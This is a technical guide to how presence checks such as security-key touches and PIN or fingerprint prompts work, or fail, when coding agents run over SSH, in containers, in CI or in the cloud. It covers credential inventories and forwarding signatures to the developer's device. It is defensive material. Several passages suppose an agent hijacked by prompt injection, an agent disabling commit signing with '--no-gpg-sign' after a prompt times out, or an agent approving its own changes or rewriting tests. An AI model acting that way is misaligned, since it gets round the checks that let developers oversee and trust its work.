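# Presence checks for coding agents that run remotely, in containers or unattended

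## What a presence check proves, and why it needs a nearby device

A presence check is a physical action a person must take before a computer can use a credential, meaning a key, token or password that opens an account or is used to verify someone's identity. Examples are touching a security key, a small device that usually plugs into a USB port, and placing a finger on a laptop's fingerprint reader. Developers rely on these checks when they log in to servers and sign their code, because malicious software that has copied a password still can't perform the physical action.

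Coding agents, which are AI systems that edit code, run commands and use tools on a developer's behalf, often work on a machine that the developer is not sitting at. The presence check may then hang, fail or be skipped without warning. How much that matters depends on what the check proves when it works, and the simplest example is a developer signing a change on her own laptop.

### How a laptop signs a commit

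Git, the version-control system that most programmers use, records each change as a commit, and a developer can have it sign every one. A signature needs a pair of keys. By the definition in NIST's *Glossary*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, the private key signs the data and the public key verifies the signature. The developer keeps the private key secret and publishes the other, so a colleague can check that the commit came from whoever controls the private key and that nobody has altered it since. With an SSH key the steps run like this:

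1. Git hands the commit to `ssh-keygen`, a program that belongs to OpenSSH. OpenSSH is the most common implementation of SSH (Secure Shell), the protocol developers use to log in to remote machines.
2. `ssh-keygen` computes a hash of the commit, a short string of bytes that changes if anything in the commit changes. It puts the hash into a signing request and sends that to the SSH agent, a program that holds private keys and makes signatures for other programs without handing over the keys.
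3. If the private key lives in hardware, the SSH agent cannot sign by itself. It passes the request to the authenticator, the hardware that holds the key and performs the presence check. This may be a security key or the secure chip inside the laptop.
4. The authenticator waits for a person. A security key typically blinks until the developer touches it. The FIDO Alliance (2026), the industry body that writes the standards for these devices, requires a wait of at least ten seconds in CTAP 2.3, the protocol between computers and separate authenticators, and calls thirty seconds reasonable.
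5. The authenticator makes the signature, which travels back through the SSH agent and `ssh-keygen` to Git, and Git stores it inside the commit.

The word "agent" has two unrelated meanings here. *SSH Agent Protocol* (Miller, 2026) uses it for a key-management component that replies to requests but never initiates anything, while a coding agent routinely initiates actions. When a coding agent runs `git commit`, the command indirectly sends a request to the SSH agent.

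A signature request to an SSH agent has three fields: the key to use, the data to sign, and some technical flags. No field identifies the program requesting the signature or its purpose, though the agent can sometimes identify the program through the operating system. If the agent does not sign, it returns the same type of failure message whether the key was missing or the person declined.

### Someone, a particular person, and agreement

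The standards distinguish three claims: someone is at the machine, a particular person is at the machine, and that person agrees to this particular action. People tend to combine all three by reading a touch as "the developer approved this".

The first claim is user presence. W3C's *Web Authentication* (WebAuthn), now at Level 3, is the web standard for signing in with such keys. It defines the test of user presence as a simple interaction with an authenticator, typically a touch, with a yes-or-no result. Anyone can pass this test, including a colleague or a child.

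The second is user verification, in which the authenticator checks a PIN, a password or a biometric such as a fingerprint before it will use the key. According to W3C, this indicates to a website that the same user came back, but not who that person is. "The same user" may be two people if both have enrolled a fingerprint on one device or both know its PIN.

The third claim is what W3C calls user consent, and its definition includes reading and understanding the prompt. CTAP also says a gesture may count as consent only if the person makes it in response to a particular prompt. A gesture alone therefore can't establish consent. Something has to show the person what she is agreeing to, and she has to read it.

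US government guidance uses the term "authentication intent" for something between the first claim and the third. *Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Fenton and colleagues, 2025), which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) numbers SP 800-63B-4, sets the current rules. Under them, a login shows intent if the person must respond explicitly to each request, for instance by pressing a button. NIST does not accept every biometric as proof of intent. A phone's front camera can catch a face while its owner is doing something else, so a face scan may need a separate tap. The authenticator itself has to establish intent, so unlocking the phone or laptop beforehand does not count. The definition is a little narrower than the name suggests, because it covers the intent to log in now, and a person can show that without any description of what the login will be used for.

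| What the person does | Someone is there | A particular person is there | She agrees to this action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Touches a security key | Yes | No | No |
| Types the key's PIN on the laptop, without a touch | No | Yes, or someone who knows the PIN | No |
| Types the PIN and touches the key | Yes | Yes, or someone who knows the PIN | No |
| Uses a fingerprint reader on the key itself | Yes | Yes, among the people enrolled | No |
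| Clicks "allow" in a dialog from the SSH agent | Probably | No | Only as far as the dialog describes it |

The PIN row reflects a FIDO Alliance rule that a PIN typed on the computer may verify the user but does not show presence. The likely reason is that the PIN passes through the computer on its way to the key, so a program that recorded it could send it again later. Keys that communicate by NFC, the short-range radio in contactless cards, are an exception, because placing the key on the reader can count as the touch for up to two minutes.

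The last column is nearly empty because of what the hardware signs. In OpenSSH's format, the security key signs a hash of an application name (usually "ssh:"), a byte of flags, a counter, and a hash of the message. None of these is a sentence a person could read, and most security keys have no screen to show one. The developer sees a blinking light, which looks the same for a commit signature and for a login to a production server, so a program can get the developer to touch the key for the wrong request. Including a readable description of the action in the signed data requires a different mechanism.

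### The touch is a flag that somebody has to check

One of those signed flags records "user present". CTAP allows an authenticator to sign without a touch. Computers routinely check whether an authenticator holds a given key by requesting a signature with the presence test switched off, and the authenticator returns one with the flag set to zero. The receiving side can therefore confirm a touch only by checking the flag.

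Go's widely used *ssh* library, which servers written in Go use to accept SSH logins, used to ignore the presence flag. It checked that a security-key signature was mathematically valid, but accepted signatures that the hardware had made without a touch. The security firm NCC Group found this flaw, CVE-2026-39831, in an audit, and it has since been fixed. The library now rejects such signatures by default, as OpenSSH does, unless the server or the user's certificate carries a setting called `no-touch-required`. That setting is legitimate, but an administrator who turned it on years ago may well have forgotten it.

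### Why it matters when the coding agent has the developer's own account

A coding agent that a developer starts on her laptop normally runs under her user account with her permissions, so it can read her files. It can also connect to her SSH agent, list the keys there and request a signature with any of them, because Miller's SSH agent protocol offers clients both operations. If the key doesn't require a presence check, the SSH agent will normally sign without showing anything on the screen.

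Yubico, which makes security keys, says in *Securing SSH with the YubiKey* that the private key stays on the device even if an attacker takes over the computer. This is true, and it means nobody can copy the key and use it later from another machine. But software on the laptop can still use the key silently by sending requests to the device while it is plugged in, unless the device requires a touch.

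NIST gives this reason for authentication intent, as a defence against malware on the person's own machine that uses the authenticator without her knowledge. A coding agent is not malware, but the same defence is useful because the agent can misread an instruction or follow text that an attacker planted in a web page or code file (prompt injection). It then has the same access to the SSH agent as malware would. Requiring a touch for every use at least prevents a mistaken or hijacked coding agent from signing a hundred things overnight.

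The check never covered everything, even with the developer in her chair. It guards the moment when a program uses the protected key, and a lot of access doesn't pass through that moment:

- **Sessions already open.** Once the developer has touched her key to log in to a server, the connection accepts commands until it closes. Web sign-in works similarly. A browser cookie keeps the session going, and NIST accepts cookies only for that purpose, as short-term secrets, and not as authentication.
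- **Tokens in files.** Command-line tools for cloud services and code hosts often store an access token in the developer's home directory. Any program that runs under her account can usually read the file and use the token, and no light blinks.
- **Actions next to the protected one.** Signing a commit and pushing it to a shared repository are separate operations. A coding agent with a stored push token can push an unsigned commit, and the touch on the signing key makes no difference unless the repository refuses unsigned work.

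A team that loses a presence check in a remote setup may be losing less protection than it thinks if a token in a file already allowed the same action. This is worth checking before building a replacement.

### Why the device has to be close

The simplest way to tie a device to a computer is a physical connection. A USB security key signs for the computer it is plugged into, and a secure chip sits inside the laptop. NIST lets designers assume that a wired connection is trustworthy because it leaves attackers little to exploit. The computer's software must also support the device, so a presence check can fail even when the user is working locally. OpenSSH has supported security keys since version 8.2 and can require a PIN for each use since 8.4, but Yubico warns that the copy Apple ships with macOS lacks security key support. Yubico recommends installing OpenSSH from Homebrew, a package manager.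 Bell's *FIDO2 SSH Auth using macOS* describes trying this on macOS Tahoe, finding a library still missing, and rebuilding OpenSSH from source.

Presence checks are also tied to the desktop. The fingerprint prompt, the PIN box and the SSH agent's optional confirmation dialog all have to appear in front of someone, usually in a graphical session on a machine where the developer has logged in. A program on a machine without a screen can trigger the request, but the machine has nowhere to display the prompt.

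Phones look like the way out, since a phone is wireless and always in a pocket. A phone can hold a passkey, a sign-in key that replaces a password, and use it to log in on a nearby computer. The designers made sure that the computer really is nearby. The FIDO Alliance's *Proximity Exchange Protocol* (2026) sets out the steps:

1. The computer displays a QR code that contains a public key and a random secret.
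2. The phone scans the code and broadcasts a short Bluetooth message, encrypted so that the computer can match it to that code.
3. The computer has to prove to the phone that it received the broadcast, and only then do the two complete an encrypted connection.

The document is a working draft with no official standing, but the method is established, and earlier versions of CTAP called it hybrid transport. After the Bluetooth step, the sign-in messages can go through an internet relay, and Yubico's *CTAP 2.3* (2026) notes that they can now travel over Bluetooth too. A computer that the phone already knows can skip the QR code, but it still has to pick up a fresh Bluetooth broadcast.

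Without the Bluetooth step, a fraudulent website could show a QR code, persuade a visitor to scan it, and have her phone log in an attacker on the other side of the world. With that step, the attacker needs a radio near the victim. NIST caps the range at 240 metres, the longest range it expects of Bluetooth, which is a loose limit but still rules out a radio in another city.

The proximity rule also blocks the developer's own server in another city. The phone cannot distinguish a rented cloud machine that shows a QR code through a remote desktop from a criminal's machine that shows one on a web page, because both are distant computers that did not receive the broadcast. When presence checks fail in remote work, they are therefore mostly working as designed, and any method that carries the check over a distance has to allow, under some control, the remote use that the proximity rule blocks.

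Four common settings separate a coding agent from the nearby device that a presence check needs, each in a different way. Over SSH, the coding agent works on a remote host while the security key stays plugged into the laptop the developer logged in from. In a container, an isolated environment with its own file system, the coding agent may run on that same laptop but have no access to the USB port, the fingerprint reader or the SSH agent. In a continuous integration (CI) job, a CI runner builds, tests and releases code automatically, with nobody logged in. A cloud agent runs on a provider's servers and keeps working after the developer has shut the laptop.

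## Finding which checks still work over SSH, in containers, in CI and in the cloud

Whether a presence check still works when a coding agent runs over SSH or in a container depends partly on the editor, the password manager and the operating system, and sometimes on whether the developer recently approved something. The reliable way to find out is to list every credential the agent can use and try each one while nobody is at the machine.

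### Hangs, refusals and unasked successes

Some requests hang because the prompt appears on a screen nobody is looking at. In *op-ssh-sign to prompt for password on terminal input*, wez, who uses the password manager 1Password, describes often logging in to a desktop computer over SSH from a couch in another part of the house. Each commit froze the SSH session while the authentication prompt waited on the desktop's screen.

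Others fail with an error that leaves the credential unused, and the wording of the error can mislead. In *CLI signin fails if biometric enabled and using ssh*, scotte_zinn describes trying to sign in to 1Password's command-line tool over SSH on 19 February 2023 and getting "authorization prompt dismissed, please try again", even though the remote shell couldn't offer the fingerprint check.

The remaining requests succeed without anyone being asked. *If You Run Long-Running Agents, Your VS Code Might Be Leaking Credentials* (2026) documents an example. A developer ran OpenClaw, a coding agent that takes instructions over WhatsApp, around the clock on a small Raspberry Pi computer. OpenClaw had a token for one repository on the code host GitHub, and the developer had switched off agent forwarding, the SSH feature that lets a remote host use the keys on a laptop. When the developer asked OpenClaw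 to clone an unrelated private repository, it failed. The developer later connected to the Pi with the code editor Visual Studio Code (VS Code) to debug something else, then sent the same request again, and the clone succeeded.

VS Code had opened a Unix socket, a channel for messages between programs on the same machine. While the editor stayed connected, any program under the same user account could use the developer's GitHub login through that socket. This happened on one person's machine, but the two attempts differed only in whether the editor was connected, so the cause is fairly clear.

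An unasked success, where a check passes without asking the developer, is more dangerous than a hang or a refusal. Hangs and refusals waste time, but they stop the work, so the developer notices that something has changed and looks for the reason. An unasked success causes no error or delay, even when the coding agent is mistaken or hijacked. Forum complaints are a poor guide to how common unasked successes are, since people rarely complain about things that work. Many popular fixes for hangs and refusals turn them into unasked successes.

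### An inventory, step by step

1. Have the coding agent run the commands itself, in the session it normally uses. Its shell may load different settings from the developer's. The software engineer Demmel, in *Coding agents in secured VS Code dev containers*, found that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, starts a shell that skips most of the usual `.bashrc` settings file. A safeguard in that file can work in her terminal and do nothing in the coding agent's.
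2. List what the coding agent can reach. `ssh-add -l` lists the keys in the SSH agent, and `git config --show-origin --get-all credential.helper` shows which programs supply Git with passwords. `compgen -e` prints the names of environment variables without their values, which keeps secrets out of the session's log. Look for sockets under `/tmp` and `/run/user`, and for token files such as `~/.aws`, `~/.npmrc`, `~/.docker/config.json` and `~/.kube/config`. Include the coding agent's own login and any outside services connected to it.
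3. Choose a harmless action that really uses each credential. `git ls-remote` on a private repository tests reading, `git push --dry-run` tests write access, and `git commit --allow-empty -S -m test` in a scratch repository makes a signature. Include a repository the coding agent should not be able to reach. Listing a key is not enough: in *vscode dev container and ssh*, a user could list two keys from inside a container, and Git still failed.
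4. Lock the screen, leave the security key plugged in and walk away. Start the tests after a short delay, each with a time limit, for example `timeout 120 git ls-remote` followed by the repository's address. Two minutes is well above the thirty seconds that CTAP calls a reasonable wait for a touch. Exit status 124 means the limit ran out. On a Mac, `timeout` usually needs a separate installation.
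5. Look at the screen before touching anything. A waiting prompt explains a hang, but other faults also cause hangs. In *Visual Studio Code remote development server and 1Password ssh config* (2022), a clone stalled inside a container with no fingerprint prompt anywhere. The container's SSH settings lacked a host name that the laptop's settings had.
6. Repeat the tests in every state that occurs in normal use: with the editor connected and disconnected, with the password manager locked and unlocked, and just after an approval. By default, one approval in 1Password covers an application and everything it starts until 1Password locks or quits. A coding agent that she starts from an approved terminal inherits the approval.

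Each line of the finished inventory needs the credential, the state, the outcome and the most damaging thing the credential could do.

### SSH and screen sharing into one's own machine

When a developer logs in to her office desktop over SSH, its prompts still open on the desktop's own monitor. In *SSH agent terminal password prompt*, a Linux user reported on 21 July 2022 that running `git push` over SSH opened a password window on the office monitor. Prompts may not appear even when the developer is at the desk. After wiredhost complained in *request* about repeated prompts from a plugin that contacted Git every ten minutes, 1Password staff eventually replied that the password manager now silences prompts from background applications. Prompts from a coding agent in a background window may also be silenced.

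On a Mac, requests are more often refused. Many programs keep their tokens in the keychain, Apple's encrypted store for passwords, which sometimes has to prompt the user before it releases or saves one. Users described these refusals in *Keychain error -25308*, a thread on Apple's developer forum, in Phoenix Trap's *Claude Code CLI over SSH on macOS* (2025), and in two threads about Cursor's coding agent, *Cursor CLI is entirely broken via SSH* and *Cursor CLI login via SSH/Mosh*.

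| When | Program | What the user saw over SSH | What got round it |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2022 | aws-vault, which stores Amazon cloud credentials | "User interaction is not allowed. (-25308)" | Nothing the user tried, including unlocking the keychain |
| October 2025 | Claude Code | "Login successful" mixed with "Missing API key" | Unlocking the keychain for that session |
| Version of 6 November 2025 | Cursor's coding agent | "Security process exited with code: 36" | Joining a terminal session started at the Mac |
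| Version of 9 January 2026 | Cursor's coding agent | "failed to store authentication tokens" | Staff suggested a terminal session started at the Mac |

An Apple support engineer explained in the thread that the 2022 error occurred because the keychain needed to interact with the user, which macOS doesn't allow in an SSH login. Programs without a window can otherwise use the keychain normally, so whether access works depends on whether the keychain has to prompt the user. A locked keychain is one of several possible reasons for a prompt.

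Screen sharing only partly helps. The aws-vault user approved the sign-in in the Mac's browser this way, but the command still failed because it was running in the SSH session. Someone sharing the screen remotely can click a button or type a password, but can't touch the Mac's fingerprint reader or security key.

The workarounds in the last column have security drawbacks. A terminal session started at the desk, and any coding agent running in it, keeps its access to the keychain after the developer leaves. If she unlocks the keychain with her password, she enters it only once, and the coding agent can then read any item that doesn't require another prompt. Grafana, a maker of monitoring software, advises unlocking the keychain in the same session that will use it and never putting the password in the command, where it would appear in the computer's list of running processes.

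Some coding agents can run remotely and still show approval prompts on the developer's device. Anthropic offers a mode in which Claude Code runs on a remote host while its interface stays on her device, and work on the host waits until she answers a prompt. If the app is disconnected, calls that need the app's own check fail after up to ten minutes. The prompts cover commands but don't protect credentials, so an approved script can use any unprotected key on the host.

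### Dev containers

A development container, or dev container, holds a project's tools on the developer's machine or a server, and the editor connects to it. Editors share credentials with the container for convenience. Visual Studio Code's *Sharing Git credentials with your container* describes how the editor copies Git settings into the container, reuses saved HTTPS logins and automatically forwards the local SSH agent if one is running. Demmel lists other channels that VS Code opens, some of which lead from the container to the host.

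| What the editor shares | What a coding agent in the container can do | Does a person still get a prompt? |
|---|---|---|
| SSH agent (`vscode-ssh-auth-*.sock`) | Request signatures with the developer's keys | Only if the key or the SSH agent on the host asks |
| Saved Git logins (`vscode-git-*.sock`) | Clone and push over HTTPS as the developer | No |
| GPG keys, an older way to sign commits | Sign commits | Only when GPG needs the passphrase again |
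| Editor commands (`vscode-ipc-*.sock`) | Run commands on the host | No |

Presence checks can work in a container, but only for keys used through an SSH agent or GPG. If the developer's key needs a touch, the request goes to her laptop and the security key blinks there. With 1Password, the prompt also appears on the laptop, but the request comes through the editor, so approving the editor once probably covers the container for hours.

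Removing the shared channels takes more than one setting. Demmel cleared the environment variables in the container's configuration file, but VS Code restored several of them when it started new processes. Clearing them in the shell's settings works for ordinary tools, but a program can still find the socket file and connect to it directly. He therefore also deletes the socket files, repeating this every thirty seconds for about five minutes because VS Code creates some of them more than a minute after it connects. An inventory taken in the first minute may miss those files.

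Other tools share different credentials with the container. DevPod, another dev-container tool, shares Docker registry logins by default but forwards GPG keys only if the developer turns that on. *SSH Agent Forwarding broken* reports that Google's editor Antigravity listed forwarding as enabled but never created the socket, while the same container worked in VS Code. *Git Credential Helper in Dev Container* describes a Cursor user's container that could not reach the editor for a saved login, and Git failed with "No such device or address".

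The suggested fixes again remove the check. In *Gpg agent forwarding is broken in dev containers*, mintuhouse reported that commit signing had stopped working in Cursor, and staff proposed mounting the directory that holds the GPG keys into the container. The coding agent can then copy the private keys unless they are stored in hardware. Anthropic's *Development containers* warns against mounting host secrets such as `~/.ssh`, and notes that with permission prompts off, a malicious project can send out anything the container can access.

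Hosted containers carry the same risk. GitHub Codespaces runs VS Code in the cloud with a GitHub login built in. Orca Security found that Codespaces automatically runs some of a repository's configuration files when a user opens the repository, SecurityWeek reported, so whoever controls those files may be able to use that login.

### CI runners

In a CI job, a touch request fails because no device is attached, and a password prompt fails or stalls because nobody can answer it. Any credential that works in CI therefore works without a person approving its use. Taking inventory mostly means reading which secrets each job receives and what permissions the job's own token has. A runner on somebody's desktop is an exception and needs the same tests as an SSH login.

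*Proper fix for "User interaction is not allowed"*, a note by lukele last active in January 2020, describes signing jobs on Mac build machines that stalled in the CI program Jenkins on a keychain prompt nobody could see. The usual fix was to log in once at the machine, run the command by hand and choose not to be asked again. *xcodebuild/codesign failing over SSH on 15.x Host OS* reports that Apple's signing tool failed over SSH with the same -25308 error until the user unlocked the keychain. Both fixes are reasonable on a dedicated build machine if the team knows that any job on it can probably use the key.

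### Cloud agents

In a cloud session, the developer's authenticator is never attached. According to Anthropic's *Configure cloud environments*, each session gets a fresh virtual machine with a clone of the repository but nothing that exists only on the developer's computer. Browser sign-in, such as single sign-on to AWS, doesn't work there, so an operation that depends on it is refused.

Ordinary Git work succeeds without a prompt. Anthropic keeps Git credentials and signing keys outside the virtual machine, and a credential proxy adds them to permitted requests. The session can push only to its current working branch. To check where the GitHub token is, the developer can ask Claude to run `echo $GH_TOKEN`. If the output is `proxy-injected`, the real token is outside the virtual machine. Any other value is a token that someone put there. Every command in the session can read that token, and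 it now appears in the transcript too.

A cloud session can also expire while it waits for someone to approve a call to a connected outside service, because Anthropic counts that wait as inactivity. Reopening the session restores the conversation but not the shell commands that were still running, so a developer who is away for an afternoon can lose work and return to find the approval prompt gone.

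### An invented working day

An invented example helps compare the settings. A coding agent works from 09:00 to 17:00, and its developer is away from 10:00 to 14:00. The agent makes 40 signed commits, one every 12 minutes from 09:06 to 16:54, and pushes six times, every 80 minutes from 09:50. At 11:00 it needs to change the production database, which customers use. At 13:00 it publishes a package. Of these 48 operations, 25 happen while the developer is away: 20 commits, three pushes, the database change and the package publication.

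When she is at her desk, her password manager requires a fingerprint for every signature. The database and the package registry each require a touch on her security key during a browser sign-in. Pushes use a saved GitHub login and require no action from her. The table covers each operation separately, assuming she is away.

| Operation | Her office Mac, over SSH | Dev container on her laptop | CI job | Cloud agent |
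|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 commits | Hang on the office screen | Hang on the laptop's screen | Refused, or unasked if the job has a signing key | Unasked, without her own key |
| 3 pushes | Refused if the keychain has to ask, otherwise unasked | Unasked while the editor is connected | Unasked if the job's token allows it | Unasked, to the working branch only |
| Database change, 11:00 | Hangs at the browser sign-in | Hangs at the browser sign-in | Refused, or unasked with a stored password | Refused |
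| Package, 13:00 | Hangs at the browser sign-in | Hangs at the browser sign-in | Refused, or unasked with a stored token | Refused |

A hang also blocks every later step. On the office Mac or in the container, the commit at 10:06 could hold up the coding agent until 14:00, and it would never reach the database change. If the command times out, the coding agent gets an error and may try something else, such as turning off signing with `--no-gpg-sign`. The container's three pushes would then deliver unsigned commits without any prompt.

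Her absence matters most for the container on her laptop, because she can answer its prompts during the four hours she is there. If she logs in to the office Mac from home all day, the prompts appear on the office screen, and all 40 commits are affected instead of 20. CI jobs and cloud agents behave the same whether she is there or not.

### Which operations need a person

The decision to restore a touch for an operation should depend on whether someone can undo the operation, how far its effects reach, and whether a later check would catch a mistake before it does harm. Restoring a touch for all 48 operations would be a poor goal, because a developer who gets a request every 12 minutes will soon approve without reading.

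| Operation | Can someone undo it? | Who is affected? | Would a later check catch a mistake? | Person needed first? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commit (40) | Yes, easily before a push | Nobody outside the working copy | Yes, tests and code review | No |
| Push to a working branch (6) | Mostly, but a leaked secret stays leaked | Colleagues and automated jobs | Yes, review before the merge | No |
| Package release (1) | Barely, since others may already have installed it | Everyone who installs it | No | Yes |
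| Production database change (1) | Only with a good backup, and perhaps with lost data | All customers | No | Yes |

Sorted this way, two of the 48 operations need a person, and both happen while she is away. The password manager prompts 20 times for commits that could have gone ahead without a prompt. A signature made without a prompt proves less, because it shows only that some program with access to the key made it. A team that treats signatures as proof that a person looked at the code should rely on review instead.

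The answers depend on what happens after the command, so the same command can belong in different rows. A push to a branch that deploys automatically is a production change. Anthropic describes a less obvious case, in which Claude can reply to review comments under the developer's GitHub name, and in some repositories a comment triggers automation that deploys infrastructure. A later check counts only if the coding agent can't bypass it. If the agent can approve its own changes or rewrite the tests, its pushes belong in the same row as the package release.

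Holding the database change until 14:00 delays it by three hours and the package by one. The delay matters little for a routine release, but a lot if the database change is meant to fix an outage. In that case, she needs a way to approve it from wherever she is.

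## Forwarding signature requests to the device in the developer's hands

A developer who is away from the machine where her coding agent runs often has another device with her, such as a second laptop or a tablet. SSH agent forwarding lets programs on the remote host send signature requests to the SSH agent on that device, so any prompt appears where she is. Whether a signature requires a touch depends on the key, not on forwarding.

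### The path of a forwarded signature

Suppose the coding agent runs on an office desktop and the developer connects to it from her laptop with `ssh -A`, the option that turns forwarding on. Miller's specification of the SSH agent protocol defines the messages, and a commit signature takes this path:

1. The laptop's SSH client opens a session on the desktop and requests agent forwarding before any shell starts.
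2. The SSH server on the desktop creates a Unix socket that is private to her account. It stores the socket's path in the session's `SSH_AUTH_SOCK` environment variable, where programs look for an SSH agent.
3. The coding agent runs `git commit` in that session. Git starts `ssh-keygen`, which connects to the socket and sends a signature request.
4. The SSH server opens a new channel back to the laptop, inside the existing encrypted connection, and passes the request along it.
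5. The laptop's SSH client hands the request to the local SSH agent.
6. The local SSH agent passes it to the authenticator. The security key in the laptop blinks, and she touches it.
7. The signature returns through the channel and the socket to `ssh-keygen`, and Git stores it in the commit.

The private key never moves. None of the protocol's standard requests returns a private key, so the desktop only ever receives signatures.

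The message that opens the channel in step 4 doesn't identify the session that caused it. If she has several terminals open over one SSH connection, the laptop can't determine whether a request came from her own shell or from the coding agent's. Several coding agents may also commit at the same moment. Miller recommends that SSH clients accept overlapping requests, because otherwise some may fail.

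If the desktop connects onward to a server with forwarding on, a request from the server still comes back to the laptop. Forwarding is off by default in OpenSSH, and 1Password recommends turning it on only for named hosts, with `ForwardAgent yes` under that host in `~/.ssh/config`. The server must also permit it through its `AllowAgentForwarding` setting. Anyone who controls the remote host can send requests through the same socket, so Miller says users should not forward to hosts they don't fully trust.

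### Making a key that needs a touch

With an ordinary key, the standard OpenSSH agent signs every forwarded request without a prompt. To require a touch, the developer needs a key protected by a security key. OpenSSH marks such keys with the suffix `-sk`.

The remote host needs OpenSSH 8.2 (2020) or later to recognise the key type. For a PIN-protected key, the laptop needs OpenSSH 8.9 (2022) or later, because forwarding always goes through the SSH agent and earlier agents could not hold such keys. OpenSSH 10.5 or later is preferable on the laptop, since 10.5 fixes a flaw that allowed some local-only operations from a remote host while the agent was locked.

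The set-up has six steps:

1. Run `ssh -V` on both machines to check the versions. A Mac also needs a copy of OpenSSH with security-key support, which Apple's lacks.
2. For a PIN, set one on the security key first. On Linux, `fido2-token -L` lists the connected keys, and `fido2-token -S` followed by the device path sets the PIN. All PIN-protected SSH keys on that device share it.
3. Run `ssh-keygen -t ed25519-sk` with the security key plugged in, and touch it when it blinks. Some devices don't support this type and need `ecdsa-sk` instead. Add `-O verify-required` to require the PIN.
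4. Register the resulting `.pub` file with the code host as a signing key. For logins, add it to `~/.ssh/authorized_keys` on the server.
5. Load the key into the laptop's SSH agent with `ssh-add ~/.ssh/id_ed25519_sk`, then run `ssh-add -T ~/.ssh/id_ed25519_sk.pub` to make a test signature.
6. Connect with `ssh -A` and run `ssh-add -L` on the remote host, which should list the key. Then configure Git there to sign with SSH and that public key, because the laptop's Git settings don't travel with the connection.

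The private key file that `ssh-keygen` writes contains only a key handle. The security key combines the handle with a secret that never leaves the device, so a thief who copies the file can't sign with it. The guide *Easily Using SSH with FIDO2/U2F Hardware Security Keys* warns against the `-O resident` option, which stores the handle on the device as well. A thief would then need only the device, unless it requires a PIN.

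| Option when making the key | What she does for each signature | What enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| None | Touches the key | The server or code host, if it checks the touch flag |
| `-O verify-required` | Enters the PIN and touches the key, or uses the key's fingerprint reader | The security key itself, if it supports credential protection |
| `-O no-touch-required` | Nothing | Nothing, and OpenSSH servers reject such logins unless an administrator allows them |

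Weisgerber's *verify-required*, a post to an OpenSSH mailing list, explains the middle row. When `ssh-keygen` makes such a key, it asks the authenticator to refuse any later use without user verification, so software on the laptop can't skip the PIN by leaving it out of the request. A program on the remote host has even less influence, because the only flags in a forwarded signature request choose between formats for RSA, an older type of key.

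### "Agent refused operation"

With a touch-only key, the developer may get no prompt except the key's light. While testing a pre-release version in 2020, Phil found that a connection hung with no output once the key was in the SSH agent, because it was waiting for a touch (*Call for testing*). This is a nuisance, but a developer who knows about it can look at the key.

The SSH agent runs in the background with no terminal, so when a key requires a PIN, the agent starts a small helper program, `ssh-askpass`, to open a dialog where the developer can type it. If the laptop doesn't have this helper, the agent returns its general failure message, and the remote host prints "agent refused operation". orsissimo, who spent days on this problem, says in *SSH Agent Forwarding with FIDO2 Keys* that most people either conclude that forwarding is broken or remove the PIN.

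The developer makes the fix on her laptop. On a Mac, orsissimo installed `ssh-askpass` from Homebrew and set two environment variables, `SSH_ASKPASS=ssh-askpass` and `SSH_ASKPASS_REQUIRE=force`. Debian has packages such as `ssh-askpass-gnome` and `ksshaskpass`. The variables have to be in the SSH agent's environment, and setting them in a terminal doesn't change an agent that is already running, so she has to restart it and load the keys again. After that, a request from the remote host opens the dialog on the laptop, and the PIN never crosses the network.

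The same error has other causes:

| Cause | How to recognise it | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| No PIN dialog on the laptop | Touch-only keys work and PIN-protected keys fail | Install `ssh-askpass` and restart the SSH agent |
| SSH agent older than 8.9 | `ssh -V` on the laptop, provided the SSH agent comes from the same installation | Upgrade |
| Security key not plugged in | Another key may succeed straight afterwards | Plug it in, or ignore the message |
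| Nobody touched the key in time | The light blinked and went out | Try again |

In a GitHub issue about the old-version problem, a user complains that Yubico's instructions give the impression that 8.2 is enough. Running `ssh-add -T` on the laptop is the quickest way to distinguish these causes from a forwarding fault. If the key fails there, changing the remote host won't help. In one thread on The Mail Archive, a user's `verify-required` key failed this test while another key passed.

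### A coding agent that started before the connection did

The steps so far work for a program that starts inside the forwarded session. A coding agent has often been running for hours before the developer connects, so plain forwarding doesn't reach it.

In July 2026, one developer published a detailed solution. Claude Code works all day on his main MacBook, including while he is at a coffee shop with an iPad or a cheap second laptop. He signs every commit with a key stored in the Mac's secure chip, and an app called Secretive requires a fingerprint or an Apple Watch approval before using the key. From the coffee shop, he could see the fingerprint prompt by sharing the Mac's screen, but he couldn't press the reader. Secretive deliberately offers no way to approve remotely.

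He therefore stopped using the Mac's key while away and signed with the key in whichever device he was holding. Each device has its own key. GitHub and the list his machines use to verify signatures both include all the public keys, so a commit passes verification no matter which device signed it.

Plain agent forwarding had three gaps:

- The SSH server deletes the socket when the connection drops, and the next connection gets a new one at an unpredictable path.
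- A program receives its environment variables when it starts. A Claude Code session from the morning keeps the morning's `SSH_AUTH_SOCK` and never learns about the socket that the afternoon's login created.
- Git has to name a key when it requests a signature. The right key is the Mac's when he is at the desk and the iPad's when he is out, so a fixed setting is wrong part of the time.

For the first two, he gave every program the same permanent path, `~/.ssh/agent.sock`, which is a symbolic link, a small file that redirects to another path. When he logs in over SSH, a script points the link at the new forwarded socket. The script runs again each time a shell displays its prompt and, if the link is broken, points it back to Secretive on the Mac. A job that runs at login gives graphical applications the same path. Claude Code can then run all day with one value of `SSH_AUTH_SOCK` while the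 socket behind it changes.

He closed the remaining gap by leaving Git's `user.signingkey` setting empty, so that Git runs the command in `gpg.ssh.defaultKeyCommand` each time it needs to sign. His command checks where the link leads. If it leads to a forwarded SSH agent, the command returns the first key that agent offers, and otherwise it returns the Mac's own key. An earlier version saved the chosen key in a file that shell prompts kept up to date, but it failed whenever a background session signed before any shell had refreshed the file.

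With this setup, one SSH login from the iPad redirects signing for the whole Mac, including the Claude Code session and any window he has open through screen sharing. He approves requests with Face ID on the iPad, or on his watch when he uses the second laptop, which has no fingerprint reader.

Then signing began to fail intermittently, and prompts appeared in the empty room again. He had typed `ssh macbook` in a terminal that was already on the Mac, so the Mac connected to itself and forwarded its own SSH agent. The script treated that agent as a remote device and sent every request through the forwarded socket, back to the Mac's fingerprint reader. To fix this, he changed his SSH settings to disable forwarding when the destination is the machine he is already on. The script also now compares the keys behind a new socket with the Mac's own, and treats the socket as local if the lists are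 identical.

The design still has some weak points. Because the command uses the first key offered, a device with several keys may supply one that GitHub doesn't know. If two devices are connected, the link points to whichever session last displayed a shell prompt, so the request may go to a tablet in a bag. Without a live SSH connection, requests go back to the Mac and wait for a touch there, and a request already waiting on the Mac does not move when he connects. In those cases he commits unsigned and signs the batch later.

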